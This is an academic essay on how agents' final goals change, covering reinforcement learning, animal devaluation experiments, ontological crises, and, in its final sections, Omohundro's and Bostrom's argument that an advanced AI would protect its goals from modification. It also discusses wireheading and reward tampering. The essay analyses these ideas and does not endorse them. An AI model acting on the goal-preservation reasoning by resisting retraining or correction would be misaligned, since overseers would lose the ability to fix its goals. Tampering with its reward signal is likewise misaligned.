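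Castelfranchi adds that not all goals start as desires. Some come from duties and other people's demands, which an agent can adopt without finding them attractive. Goals can also become partly independent of the reasons for adopting them. Holton and colleagues cite the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people take up a sport for exercise or company but, once playing, are driven by the urge to win. A player who learns halfway through a game that it isn't improving their health may well keep playing, whereas a model that treats winning only as a means predicts that they will lose interest.

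## Does a learning agent discover what is valuable, or only how to get it?

The agents in most belief-desire-intention models start with goals that a designer or user has written down. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent starts without such goals. It tries different actions, receives a number called the *reward signal* after each one, and learns to maximize the total. Computer scientists use reinforcement learning to build agents, and psychologists and neuroscientists use it to model people and other animals. Such an agent can come to pursue things it was at first indifferent to. It may have discovered that they are valuable, or only that they lead to reward.

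### How an agent learns what to expect

In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a situation is the total reward that the agent can expect from then on, given how it usually acts. A *value function* assigns this number to every situation. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, illustrates the difference between value and reward with the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding, and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has a high value because it leads to the coffee.

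An agent can learn these numbers by *temporal-difference learning*:

new V(s) = old V(s) + α × (r + V(s′) − old V(s))

V(s) is the value of the present situation, V(s′) is the value of the next one, and r is the reward that comes with the move between them. The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between what the agent expected and what it found. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. (Many versions also count later rewards for less.)

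*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese, a reward of 1. Suppose that the sound's value starts at 0, that nothing of value follows the cheese, and that the learning rate α is 0.5. The prediction error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the sound's value rises to 0.5. The next time, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. Now suppose a light comes on before the sound. No cheese arrives with the sound, but the sound is already worth 0.75, so the light gets a value of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. In this way, value spreads backwards from the reward to whatever regularly comes before it.

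In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that the firing of dopamine neurons in mammals closely follows this prediction error. Haas takes this as a reason to think that reinforcement learning captures something about real minds. However, researchers still debate whether brains explicitly represent the values of actions (Fox and Loewenstein 2025, *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*).

According to the *reward hypothesis*, we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of some reward signal. For an agent that fits this description, the rewards serve as fundamental preferences, and the value function is derived from them. The agent then learns only how to get what it was already set up to seek. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis leaves out some goals, because an agent whose reward is a single number must compare all outcomes and trade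 them off on one scale. The hypothesis does not fit someone who cannot rank a friendship against a career but would not call them equally good either. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify exactly what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold.

### Stored values and fresh calculations

The mouse's value for the sound is a stored number, with no record that the sound leads to cheese or why cheese was worth having. Agents that rely on such numbers are *model-free*. A *model-based* agent stores what leads to what, and works out the value of an action when it needs to. If the mouse has just eaten all the cheese it wants, a model-based calculation can lower the value of the sound at once, but the stored value stays at 0.75 until the mouse hears the sound again and finds the cheese disappointing.

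*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) explains why it would make sense for a brain to use both stored values and a model. Stored values are available immediately, but they take many experiences to learn and quickly go out of date. A model makes better use of limited experience, but searching through a long series of possible consequences takes a lot of computation. When the two methods give different values, a brain might rely on whichever is less uncertain. The methods may also interact. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar, 2022) reports evidence that people's model-based reasoning alters their stored values.

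The formulas for desirability describe how a model-based agent should respond to new information. An agent that acts on a stored value can keep pursuing something after the reason for pursuing it has gone, and to an observer this looks like wanting it for its own sake.

### What rats do when a reward goes bad

Psychologists can tell stored values from fresh calculations by *outcome devaluation*, in which they make a reward less attractive after an animal has learned to work for it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first such experiment to use illness, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then gave some rats the pellets together with injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill, and gave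 others the pellets and injections at separate times. In the test, the lever produced nothing, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about pressing it. The rats that had received the pellets and injections together pressed less than the others.

Temporal-difference learning alone cannot explain this result, because the rats had not pressed the lever since the pellets lost their value. They must have remembered which food the lever used to deliver.

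Later experiments suggested that knowing this was not always enough. In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose in one session and then made them ill once. In the next test, only the rats that had tasted sucrose again beforehand pressed less. If the rats had simply learned that sucrose was a sign of coming illness, the others should have pressed less too. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the rats had to taste sucrose again to learn that it now disgusted them, a process they call *incentive learning*. Similarly, someone who was ill after eating prawns may not realise that they now dislike them until they next try one.

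Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same pattern without making any rats ill. They gave 32 rats a flavoured drink, half of them while thirsty and half while not. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Finally, Lopez and colleagues tested half of each group while thirsty and half while not, again with a lever that produced nothing:

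| State when first given the drink | State in the test | Presses in the test, compared with the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Losing their thirst made rats press less only if they had already tried the drink when they weren't thirsty. The other three groups did not differ reliably from one another. In another experiment, with 36 rats, a lever earned one drink and a chain another. Once the rats were no longer thirsty, they did less of the action that had earned the drink they had already tried when not thirsty, so the change was specific to one goal and the action that achieved it.

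The evidence is mixed on whether rats must taste a food again after it has been paired with illness before they work less for it. In the 1990s, Robert Rescorla found that rats worked less for a food after a single pairing with illness, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues think that whether rats need to taste the food again depends on how close the action is to the food. In one of their experiments, 16 thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Rats that became ill immediately afterwards performed the second action less often the next day than rats that became ill six hours later, but the two groups performed the first action equally often. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced only the first action. So when a final goal loses its value, an agent may devalue the last step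 towards it straight away and the earlier steps only later, whereas Jeffrey's theory requires the agent to revise them all together.

The effect of devaluation also depends on the amount of practice. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats responded to devaluation midway through training, but not early or late. If behavior gradually comes to depend on stored values with practice, we would expect the late insensitivity but not the early insensitivity.

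### A repulsive lever that became attractive

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes a case in which rats did not need to retaste anything. Whenever one metal lever slid into the cage with a sound, a tube squirted salt water three times as concentrated as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

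Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever appeared without salt. The rats approached it on its first appearance, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other levers did not change. When Robinson and Berridge later gave them the salt water, they mostly reacted as if it tasted good. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction, although the rats had not tasted such concentrated salt since the day of the deficiency.

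A purely model-free rat should still have avoided the lever, since all its experience with the lever had been unpleasant. Dayan and Berridge argue that the lever made the rats expect *saltiness*, not just something unpleasant, and that their bodily state then determined what saltiness was worth. A rat that relied only on how good salt had been in the past would have misjudged its value here, even with an excellent model of which events followed which.

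An agent does not need an elaborate model to revalue a goal, as long as its stored predictions specify which type of reward is coming. In *Reward Bases*, a model of dopamine responses, the agent keeps a separate prediction for each type of reward and weights it by how much it currently values that type. The model accounts for a drop in dopamine on the first trial after devaluation. The same idea could explain the salt lever. If the lever predicts 4 units of salt, its value is −4 when salt has a weight of −1, and becomes 4 if sodium deficiency changes the weight to 1.

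Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that in some earlier studies, sodium-deficient rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it while deficient. They suggest that their own result differed because of the distinctive lever. Dayan and Berridge add that rats may choose actions by remembering how good an outcome was, while a cue can bring the taste itself to mind. Other evidence also suggests that a cue's value can change without new pairings. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) let rats eat their fill and found that a food cue then triggered less dopamine release, even before food had followed the cue again.

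Nothing in the salt experiment suggests that the rats' beliefs about the lever changed. They seem to have expected salt throughout, but its attainment value rose because their bodies needed it. Someone who prefers to redescribe changes of taste could still say that the rats had an unchanging preference for salt when they lack sodium. Either way, the salt's value was not simply a summary of the rewards they had previously received from it.

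### What is reward in an animal?

A programmer decides what earns points in a video game, but nobody awards points to a rat or a person. Haas quotes Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, who call this the paradox of reward. Animals receive only sensations from the world, such as the taste of an apple, and something in the animal has to turn these into reward. De Font-Reaulx adds that theorists expect reward to be both a simple signal that updates values and what the agent is ultimately trying to obtain.

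De Font-Reaulx uses *nativism* for the view that evolution has wired animals to get positive or negative reward from certain things, such as rich food, sex and injury. On this view, everything else, including a $20 bill, gets its value by predicting these things. Nativism fits temporal-difference learning well, and it implies that experience teaches an animal only how to get what it innately seeks.

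The usual objection is that science and love would then be mere means to innate rewards, but they don't seem that way to the people who pursue them. Nativists can answer that the origin of a desire is different from its object. In Timothy Schroeder's example, reward leads a small child to want the mother's presence for itself. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* makes a similar point about artificial agents that plan. Rewards shape the agent's desires, but the agent plans by consulting those desires, which are usually about things in its world model other than reward. This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it means that the agent is no longer trying to obtain reward, so reward has only one of the two roles de Font-Reaulx gives it.

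**Fulfilled goals.** Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also develop "cognitive setpoints", goals such as getting married or going to graduate school that work like the body's set levels for temperature and blood sugar. People then compute reward from their distance to the goal. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, compare two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other trying to win a slalom race. The skiers notice different things, consider different moves and find different results rewarding. Molinaro and Collins also cite evidence that runners' satisfaction with a marathon depends on their target time, and that people can treat a new, otherwise neutral outcome as a reward as soon as it fits their current goal.

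This view allows for a desire to prove a mathematical conjecture, but de Font-Reaulx objects that it leads to a regress. If people learn their final goals, something must already determine which goals are worth learning. If that is another learned final goal, something must have determined that it was worth learning too, and so on. Molinaro and Collins admit that their theory can become somewhat circular, and suggest that the circularity might even help explain habits and addiction.

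They also describe where goals might get their value. Someone may decide to become a doctor because of the salary and the comforts it would bring. This explanation traces the goal back to innate needs, but it makes becoming a doctor a means of meeting them. People also adopt goals from one another, which psychologists call *goal contagion*. Copying could supply a final goal without relying on an earlier one, but it isn't obvious that someone who copies a goal has learned anything about whether it is worth having. The evidence in this approach is strongest on the effects of goals people already have.

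De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence of a hidden quantity he calls *basic value*. He compares this to vision. The brain uses the pattern of light on the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, not to estimate the state of the retina. In the same way, the mind uses a sweet taste to estimate how valuable a food is.

On this view, the regress does not arise because the target never changes, only the agent's estimate of which things have basic value. Other information can also affect the estimate. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of wanting a donut, reading that it contains 600 calories, and wanting it less. Nativists could also explain this if the person already wants to be healthy. A better test of the evidential view would be whether people discount a reward once they know what produced it. For instance, someone who realises that a film moved them only because of the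 music may decide that the story was not so good.

It is less clear what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity the mind represents and tries to increase, and denies that this commits him to objective values. He imagines Kurt, who tries to be as holy as possible. We can explain what Kurt does even if holiness doesn't exist. But if it doesn't, Kurt revises his beliefs about holiness without discovering anything, since there is nothing for them to be true of. The theory shows how an agent could treat its goals as discoveries, but whether they are depends on whether there is something to find, which de Font-Reaulx regards as a separate question.

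### Would a learner seek the signal itself?

If an agent's only aim is a high reward signal, its best option is to produce the signal directly, for example by pressing a button connected to its reward system. Researchers call this *wireheading*. De Font-Reaulx uses it as an objection to nativism, because people generally treat similar behaviour, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem and can resist it when they reflect.

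*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* distinguishes a *strong* wireheading drive, in which the agent wants nothing but a higher reward, from a *weak* one, in which the agent wants more reward other things being equal. Humans plausibly have only a weak one. According to the essay, the same is probably true of artificial agents that learn a model and use it to plan, partly because of how prediction errors work. Suppose a child learns early on that sweets bring a reward of 1. Once the child expects this reward, the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0. If the child later learns that certain brain signals also come before the reward, no error is left to make those signals desirable, and the child goes on wanting sweets.

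A drive for reward could still develop if the agent happened to be thinking about the reward signal when an unexpected reward arrived. An agent that doesn't wirehead may also still have learned the wrong goals. *Reward Function Design* explains that agents of this kind usually judge plans by their learned values, which can diverge from the true rewards in situations unlike their training.

De Font-Reaulx replies instead that an agent that treats reward as evidence has no more reason to manufacture it than a driver who wants to save fuel has to tamper with the fuel gauge. The agent could discount a reward that it knew came from a button, just as we can discount how a line looks once we know that an optical illusion makes it look longer.

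To discover what is valuable from a reward signal, an agent has to know where the signal came from. It also needs some prior beliefs about how rewards relate to basic value, and it can't learn all of these from the rewards themselves. De Font-Reaulx considers an agent for which healthy eating has basic value but whose reward signal responds to sugar. If the agent uses simple temporal-difference learning, its estimates never converge on the right values, however much it eats.

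### An agent unsure of its objective

Reward is only one possible source of evidence about what to pursue. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a robot and a person both do well to the extent that the person gets what they want, but at first only the person knows what that is. The robot has to learn it, for instance by watching the person. De Font-Reaulx cites this work as related to his own model.

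Suppose a gardening robot does not know whether its owner wants an old hedge removed. Removing it is worth 10 if the owner wants it gone and −10 if the owner wants to keep it. Leaving it alone is worth 0. The robot's credence that the owner wants it gone is 0.7, so removing it has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

The robot fetches a saw, and the owner frowns. Suppose a frown is four times as likely if the owner wants to keep the hedge. By Bayes's rule, the credence that the owner wants it gone falls to

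0.7 / (0.7 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.7 / 1.9 ≈ 0.37

The expected value of removing the hedge is now 0.37 × 10 − 0.63 × 10 ≈ −2.6, so the robot leaves it alone. If the robot had asked beforehand, it would have removed the hedge only if the owner wanted it gone, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. That is 3 more than going ahead without asking, so the robot should ask as long as any loss from asking is less than 3.

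It seems natural to say that the frown taught the robot that its goal was a bad one. But we can describe the same robot as having a single fixed utility function:

| | The owner wants the hedge gone | The owner wants to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot removes the hedge | 10 | −10 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 |

The frown changes the probability of each column but not the numbers in the table. The calculation is the same as in the Florida example, with the owner's wishes in place of the weather.

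The same construction works for any number of possible objectives. Suppose objective i gives world w a utility of uᵢ(w). We can treat each pair of a world and an objective as one larger possibility and define

U(w, i) = uᵢ(w)

The expected value of a goal G is then Σ U(w, i) × P(w, i | G), which is Jeffrey's formula for desirability. Learning changes only the credences P, while U stays fixed. Broome's proposal that people should want things according to their expected goodness has the same form. The construction requires measuring all the objectives on one scale. In the example, we had to assume that respecting a wish to keep the hedge matters exactly as much as respecting a wish to remove it.

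So uncertainty about an objective doesn't by itself show that final goals can change. We can say that the robot always had the final goal of giving the owner what they want. Unlike adding "on Tuesday" to the goal of having a cup of tea, this description lets us predict that the robot should ask questions when asking takes little effort, and that a frown should change its estimate of what the owner wants by a definite amount. We can also easily say what the robot is uncertain about, because the owner has wishes. In de Font-Reaulx's model, basic value takes the place of those wishes, and the doubts about Kurt's holiness apply.

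Like any agent that learns by Bayes's rule, the robot can discover only objectives to which it already gave some credence. If the owner wants half the hedge cut back and the robot has never considered that possibility, it can't learn this from the owner's frowns, however often it sees them.

### Values in the way we divide up possibilities

All of these models assume that the agent has already divided the world into situations and options. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that people's values lie partly in this division, called a *state space*. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks the rule against mixing meat and dairy matters, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?"

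The question Masha asks could affect what she eats, even if how much she likes each dish stays the same. Suppose she would enjoy spicy meat at 10, mild meat at 2, spicy dairy at 7 and mild dairy at 6. To save effort, she first picks the category with the higher average and then the best dish in it. If she asks whether to have meat or dairy, meat averages 6 and dairy 6.5, so she ends up with the spicy dairy dish. If she asks whether to have something spicy or mild, the averages are 8.5 and 4, so she ends up with the spicy meat.

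An agent with unlimited time would compare all four dishes and choose the spicy meat however it grouped them, so Aronowitz restricts her argument to agents like us, who have limited time and memory.

Aronowitz considers the reply that Masha's question is only a leftover of what she used to value, and accepts it for some artificial agents. If we built three robots for a maze, one to trim the hedges, one to find a way through and one to clear the paths, we would choose a state space to suit each robot's goal. The trimmer would need to represent the height of the hedges, while the navigator could manage with a floor plan. Someone who saw only the state spaces could guess which robot had which goal, but we would have set the goals before choosing the state spaces.

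Aronowitz argues that people's state spaces also have other sources. When psychologists asked French and German speakers to press a key whenever a new event began in a video, the French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction. French tends to use a new verb for such a change, while German often doesn't. People also have good reason not to reorganise their memories every time their values change, because it would take a lot of effort and they might change their minds again. Since these divisions affect people's choices but don't follow from their current rewards, Aronowitz concludes that they are part of what it is for people to value things.

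Her evidence supports the claim that old divisions can outlast the values behind them, although she knows of no experiments on cases like Masha's. Whether these divisions count as values is more debatable. A habit of asking about meat and dairy can change what Masha eats without her caring about the difference, and she might drop the habit without regret if someone pointed it out. But even if it is only a habit, a prediction of her lunch based on her beliefs and her enjoyment of each dish would be wrong.

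## What happens to a goal when the concepts it is stated in are replaced?

Masha kept sorting food into meat and dairy after she stopped believing in the rule behind the categories, but sometimes an agent learns something that undermines the categories themselves. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The machine has learned classical physics, and its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. It then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. De Blanc calls this kind of situation an *ontological crisis*, because an agent's *ontology* is its model of what the world contains.

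Jeffrey's formula for desirability requires a utility for every possible world. The machine has utilities only for worlds made of atoms, so it can't use the formula to decide what to do.

Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, since the sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because we care about the room rather than the readings, which the machine might tamper with. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes giving the agent a description of the things that matter, which it then tries to match to something in its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps looking.

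### Things that don't exist and things made of parts

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then discovers that there are no souls. A missionary who has devoted her life to saving souls could also conclude that there are none.

Although Tegmark suggests that discoveries like this can leave a goal undefined, the missionary's goal still seems to be defined, because she now expects to save no souls whatever she does. If she keeps a credence of 0.001 that souls exist, and preaching would save ten of them if they did, preaching saves 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 souls on average, while gardening saves none. If saving souls is all she wants, she should carry on preaching.

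*Ontology identification* describes an artificial agent in a similar position. Its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bound to four others. Its designers know nothing of nuclear physics, so it can consider only universes in which atoms have no parts. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what its camera shows. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains this computer. An agent that believed in quarks but didn't care about any universe made of them would behave identically.

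Diamonds and souls seem to be different cases, because diamonds still exist after the discovery of the nucleus. A commenter on *Ontological crisis in humans* suggests that finding out something isn't real is much harder to cope with than finding out it isn't fundamental. The reference entry *Ontological crisis* gives losing faith in God as a clear human example. *Ontological crisis in humans* disagrees, because a world without gods can be described in the old terms, with the number of gods set to zero. That seems right about the believer's picture of the world, but someone whose goals all depended on God may still have to rebuild most of them.

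### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's method is for agents whose models have a finite number of states. In each model, an action moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state gives the agent certain observations. The possible actions and observations are the same in both models. The method has four steps:

1. Write down the old model and the new one as tables of probabilities.
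2. Set up a map from new states to old ones, and another from old states to new ones. The maps are probabilistic, so a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another.
3. Adjust the maps until each model imitates the other as closely as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back, we should get what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and corresponding states should give the same observations. The method measures the errors by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises their total.
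4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

new U(s) = Σ P(s corresponds to t) × old U(t)

Here s is a new state and the sum runs over the old states t.

De Blanc tried this on a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays in place if it tries to go past either end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while the other cells have a utility of 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

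To find the maps, de Blanc used hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. This is the best map from ten attempts, with a second goal added for comparison:

| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
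| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The robot should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions a less plausible answer, that it should stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it had thought. The map rules this out because only the fifth cell looks like a right end.

The maps reproduce movement less well. Suppose the robot moves right from new cell 2 to new cell 3. Translated into the old model, new cell 2 becomes old cell 2, and moving right leads to old cell 3. The return map then gives new cell 4 a probability of 0.715 and the correct answer, new cell 3, only 0.283. Some error is unavoidable, because crossing the corridor takes four steps in one model and three in the other. Translating new cell 3 into the old model and back returns cell 3 only 27.6 per cent of the time, so De Blanc's observation that such a round trip nearly recovers the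 original state holds for the two ends of the corridor but not for cell 3.

### What the choice of map leaves open

The search found several *local optima*, maps that no small change would improve. Another map could give the cells different values. The method also weights errors about movement and errors about observations equally, but a designer could reasonably choose other weights. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

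A more basic difficulty is that the maps depend only on how states behave, not on why the agent valued them. If the robot wanted to be in the second cell because it contained a charging socket, new cell 3 is worth 1 if the socket is there and 0 if it isn't, but the method gives it a value of 0.503.

The missionary's case shows how badly this can go. Suppose her old model has two states after death, "in heaven" and "not in heaven", which look the same to her and last for ever. Her new model has only "dead". Considering only these three states, nothing distinguishes the two old ones, so the best map matches "dead" to each with a probability of 1/2. If heaven is worth 1 and its absence 0, every death now has a definite value of 0.5, however the person lived, which has nothing to do with what she cared about.

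Colthurst (2013) argues that an agent shouldn't usually need to construct the map, because the evidence for a new theory normally shows how it relates to the old one. He also objects to how the method transfers utility from the old theory to the new one. Suppose a robot on a line with positions 0 to 9 wants to get as far along as possible, so the utility of each position is its number. It then discovers that each position consists of ten smaller ones, numbered 0 to 99 along the line. If the map matches each small position to the old one that contains it, positions 80 to 89 all have a utility of 8, and the robot has no reason to move from 80 to 89.

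Colthurst proposes that the robot choose the most plausible utility function whose average over each group of ten equals the old value. For instance, the values could rise steadily from 7.55 at position 80 to 8.45 at position 89. The designer has to supply "meta-preferences", such as a preference for smooth or simple functions, to determine which functions are plausible. A commenter correctly replies that de Blanc's maps can produce gradual changes because they are probabilistic. However, the best-fitting map won't necessarily produce the changes the agent would want.

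### Concepts that survive a change of theory

Another response is to stop defining utility over complete physical worlds. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* calls that approach *reductive utility* and argues against it. An agent could instead value propositions such as "the room is warm" without calculating their value from a full physical description, as Jeffrey's theory allows. The machine would then keep its goal after it stopped believing in atoms. Part of the translation problem would remain as a question about what to believe, because the machine would still need to know which quantum states make a room warm.

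Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another model. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them by different hidden variables. Bob's variables must account for every connection between the two parts. Alice can be certain that Bob's variables determine hers if hers meets two conditions:

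- *Mediation*: once you know the value of the variable, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out the value of the variable from either part alone.

If each part reveals the variable, the parts have it in common, and Bob's variables must contain everything the parts have in common. This redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use a complete description of just one part as his hidden variable, and his model might then lack anything Alice could not work out from that part.

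The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container approximately meets both conditions. You can measure it in any region of moderate size, and once you know it, the detailed motion in one region gives almost no further information about the motion in a distant one. The theorem allows for small errors of this kind. So de Blanc's machine should be able to find temperature in its quantum model, as long as that model makes the same predictions about two such regions and explains the connection between them.

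The guarantee is less useful for other goals. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents have no such variable in common for some parts of the world, and that they still have to work out which words refer to which variables. A soul that leaves no observable trace fails the redundancy condition. Even when a concept carries over, the theorem doesn't show that an agent should keep valuing what the concept refers to.

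### One goal reinterpreted, or a different goal?

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world may well change its final goal as that understanding develops, because a goal has meaning only within such an understanding. He is replying to the view that a rational agent would keep its final goal because changing it would make the original goal harder to achieve. He thinks this view wrongly treats the goal as separate from the agent's beliefs.

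Totschnig takes an example from Steve Petersen, in which a machine's goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. The machine must decide whether something still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. If it doesn't, the machine has a reason to stop before it has used up everything. Petersen suggests that specifying the exact alloy, shape and size might avoid the question. Totschnig replies that technical terms also rest on theories. The definition of the metre, for instance, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. He compares such a goal to one that mentions phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released by burning. We could read the phlogiston goal as the people who wrote it did, and conclude that nobody can achieve it, or we could ask what they would have meant if they had known what we know.

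The obvious reply is that the agent has kept its goal and has only learned more about what the goal involves. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* makes the best case for this. In its example, people value warmth in the world for its own sake, and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Hot water is still hot, and the motion of its particles is what its heat consists of, so they need not conclude that heat doesn't exist and that they have lost what they wanted. Arbital argues that if they preferred warm summers to cold ones before, they should by default still do so.

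Jeffrey's formula bases a goal's new value on what the agent already wanted on the assumption that the news was true, which suggests a way to tell the two kinds of change apart. If these people would have said beforehand that they wanted warm summers even if heat turned out to be motion, they have reinterpreted one goal. If they had no attitude toward that possibility, perhaps because they couldn't have described it, their old values don't settle what they should want now.

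Once an agent whose goal is to make diamonds learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. *Ontology identification* points out that either answer settles a question of value. Two agents with the same original goal and the same evidence could answer differently without either going against anything it had wanted. Both would still want ordinary diamonds, so it seems better to say that each has extended its goal than that it has adopted a new one.

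How a concept is extended can matter a great deal. *Ontology identification* compares the carbon-14 question to asking whether a chimpanzee, which has some human mental abilities but not others, is a person. According to *Ontological crisis in humans*, people mostly avoid such questions by continuing to think in terms of themselves, other people and ordinary objects, and using physics only for particular predictions. The essay expresses doubt that this would still work if, for example, a mind could be copied a vast number of times.

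Arbital concedes that someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as someone who kept caring. It also describes a person who defines goodness as whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. This person could despair, look for the nearest thing to God, or go back to the feelings they had before they adopted the theory and apply those to the world as they now see it. Arbital describes the last option as the most appealing but says all three are consistent. If the missionary wanted to save souls because she cared about people's lasting good, her concern for souls was derived from that goal, and she could start caring for the sick. If she valued getting souls into heaven purely for its own sake, she has no earlier goal to go back to.

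Totschnig anticipates the reply that the agent's goal stays the same in name. He answers that we can't predict how a learning machine will come to understand the words its goal is stated in, so for all practical purposes it decides what its goal is. But unpredictable behaviour isn't evidence of a new goal. Most people can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, even though they know its goal is to win. His argument does show that knowing a goal's wording may not be enough to predict what an agent will do.

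*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar claim about values such as helpfulness. It argues that AI-generated misinformation turns helpfulness into a different concept, and that this differs from a change in statistics, which retraining on new data could in principle correct. We could also say that helpfulness still means the same thing but different actions are now helpful. This description fits better if the people who first specified the value would agree, once they knew the facts, that those actions are helpful.

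Totschnig also makes an argument he considers incontrovertible, that a general AI would understand that a goal has authority only if it serves some value, and so would adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. A follower of Hume can accept that the machine would understand this about justification, but deny that this would change what it wants. The argument also leads to the kind of regress that de Font-Reaulx found in learned final goals, unless the machine accepts some value without a further value to justify it. Totschnig doesn't rule out that this value could be the goal its designers gave it.

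## Would a rational agent protect its final goals from change?

Totschnig expects a machine's final goal to change as its understanding of the world develops. He was arguing against a well-known prediction by Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, that almost all advanced artificial agents will protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that a system will have unless its designers counteract it.

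### The argument for goal preservation

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent is more likely to act in ways that achieve its present final goals if it still has those goals later. It therefore has a reason now to prevent anyone, including itself, from altering them. The agent only needs to value keeping its goals as a means to achieving them. The argument applies to any final goals that concern the future.

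In the usual thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would be glad to kill after taking it, but he has to decide beforehand, when he still wants people to live. He foresees that taking the pill would lead to deaths, so he refuses.

Bostrom limits the argument for goal preservation to final goals. An intelligent agent will routinely want to change its instrumental goals when it learns new information, because keeping a useless means would make its final goals harder to achieve. Preserving final goals is therefore compatible with what decision theory implies about derived preferences.

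Bostrom thinks an artificial agent could care even more about keeping its final goals than about surviving. A program that can copy itself loses little if one copy stops running, as long as the others have the same goals. People, by contrast, usually value survival for its own sake. They also often seem happy to let their final goals drift, which Bostrom suggests may be because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Someone unsure what they ultimately want has good reason to let their opinion about it change.

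### Which utility function judges the future?

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig, makes two conditions of the argument explicit. The agent must care only about maximising its utility function, and it must be intelligent enough to predict which actions would alter that function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the agent must also judge the future by its current utility function.

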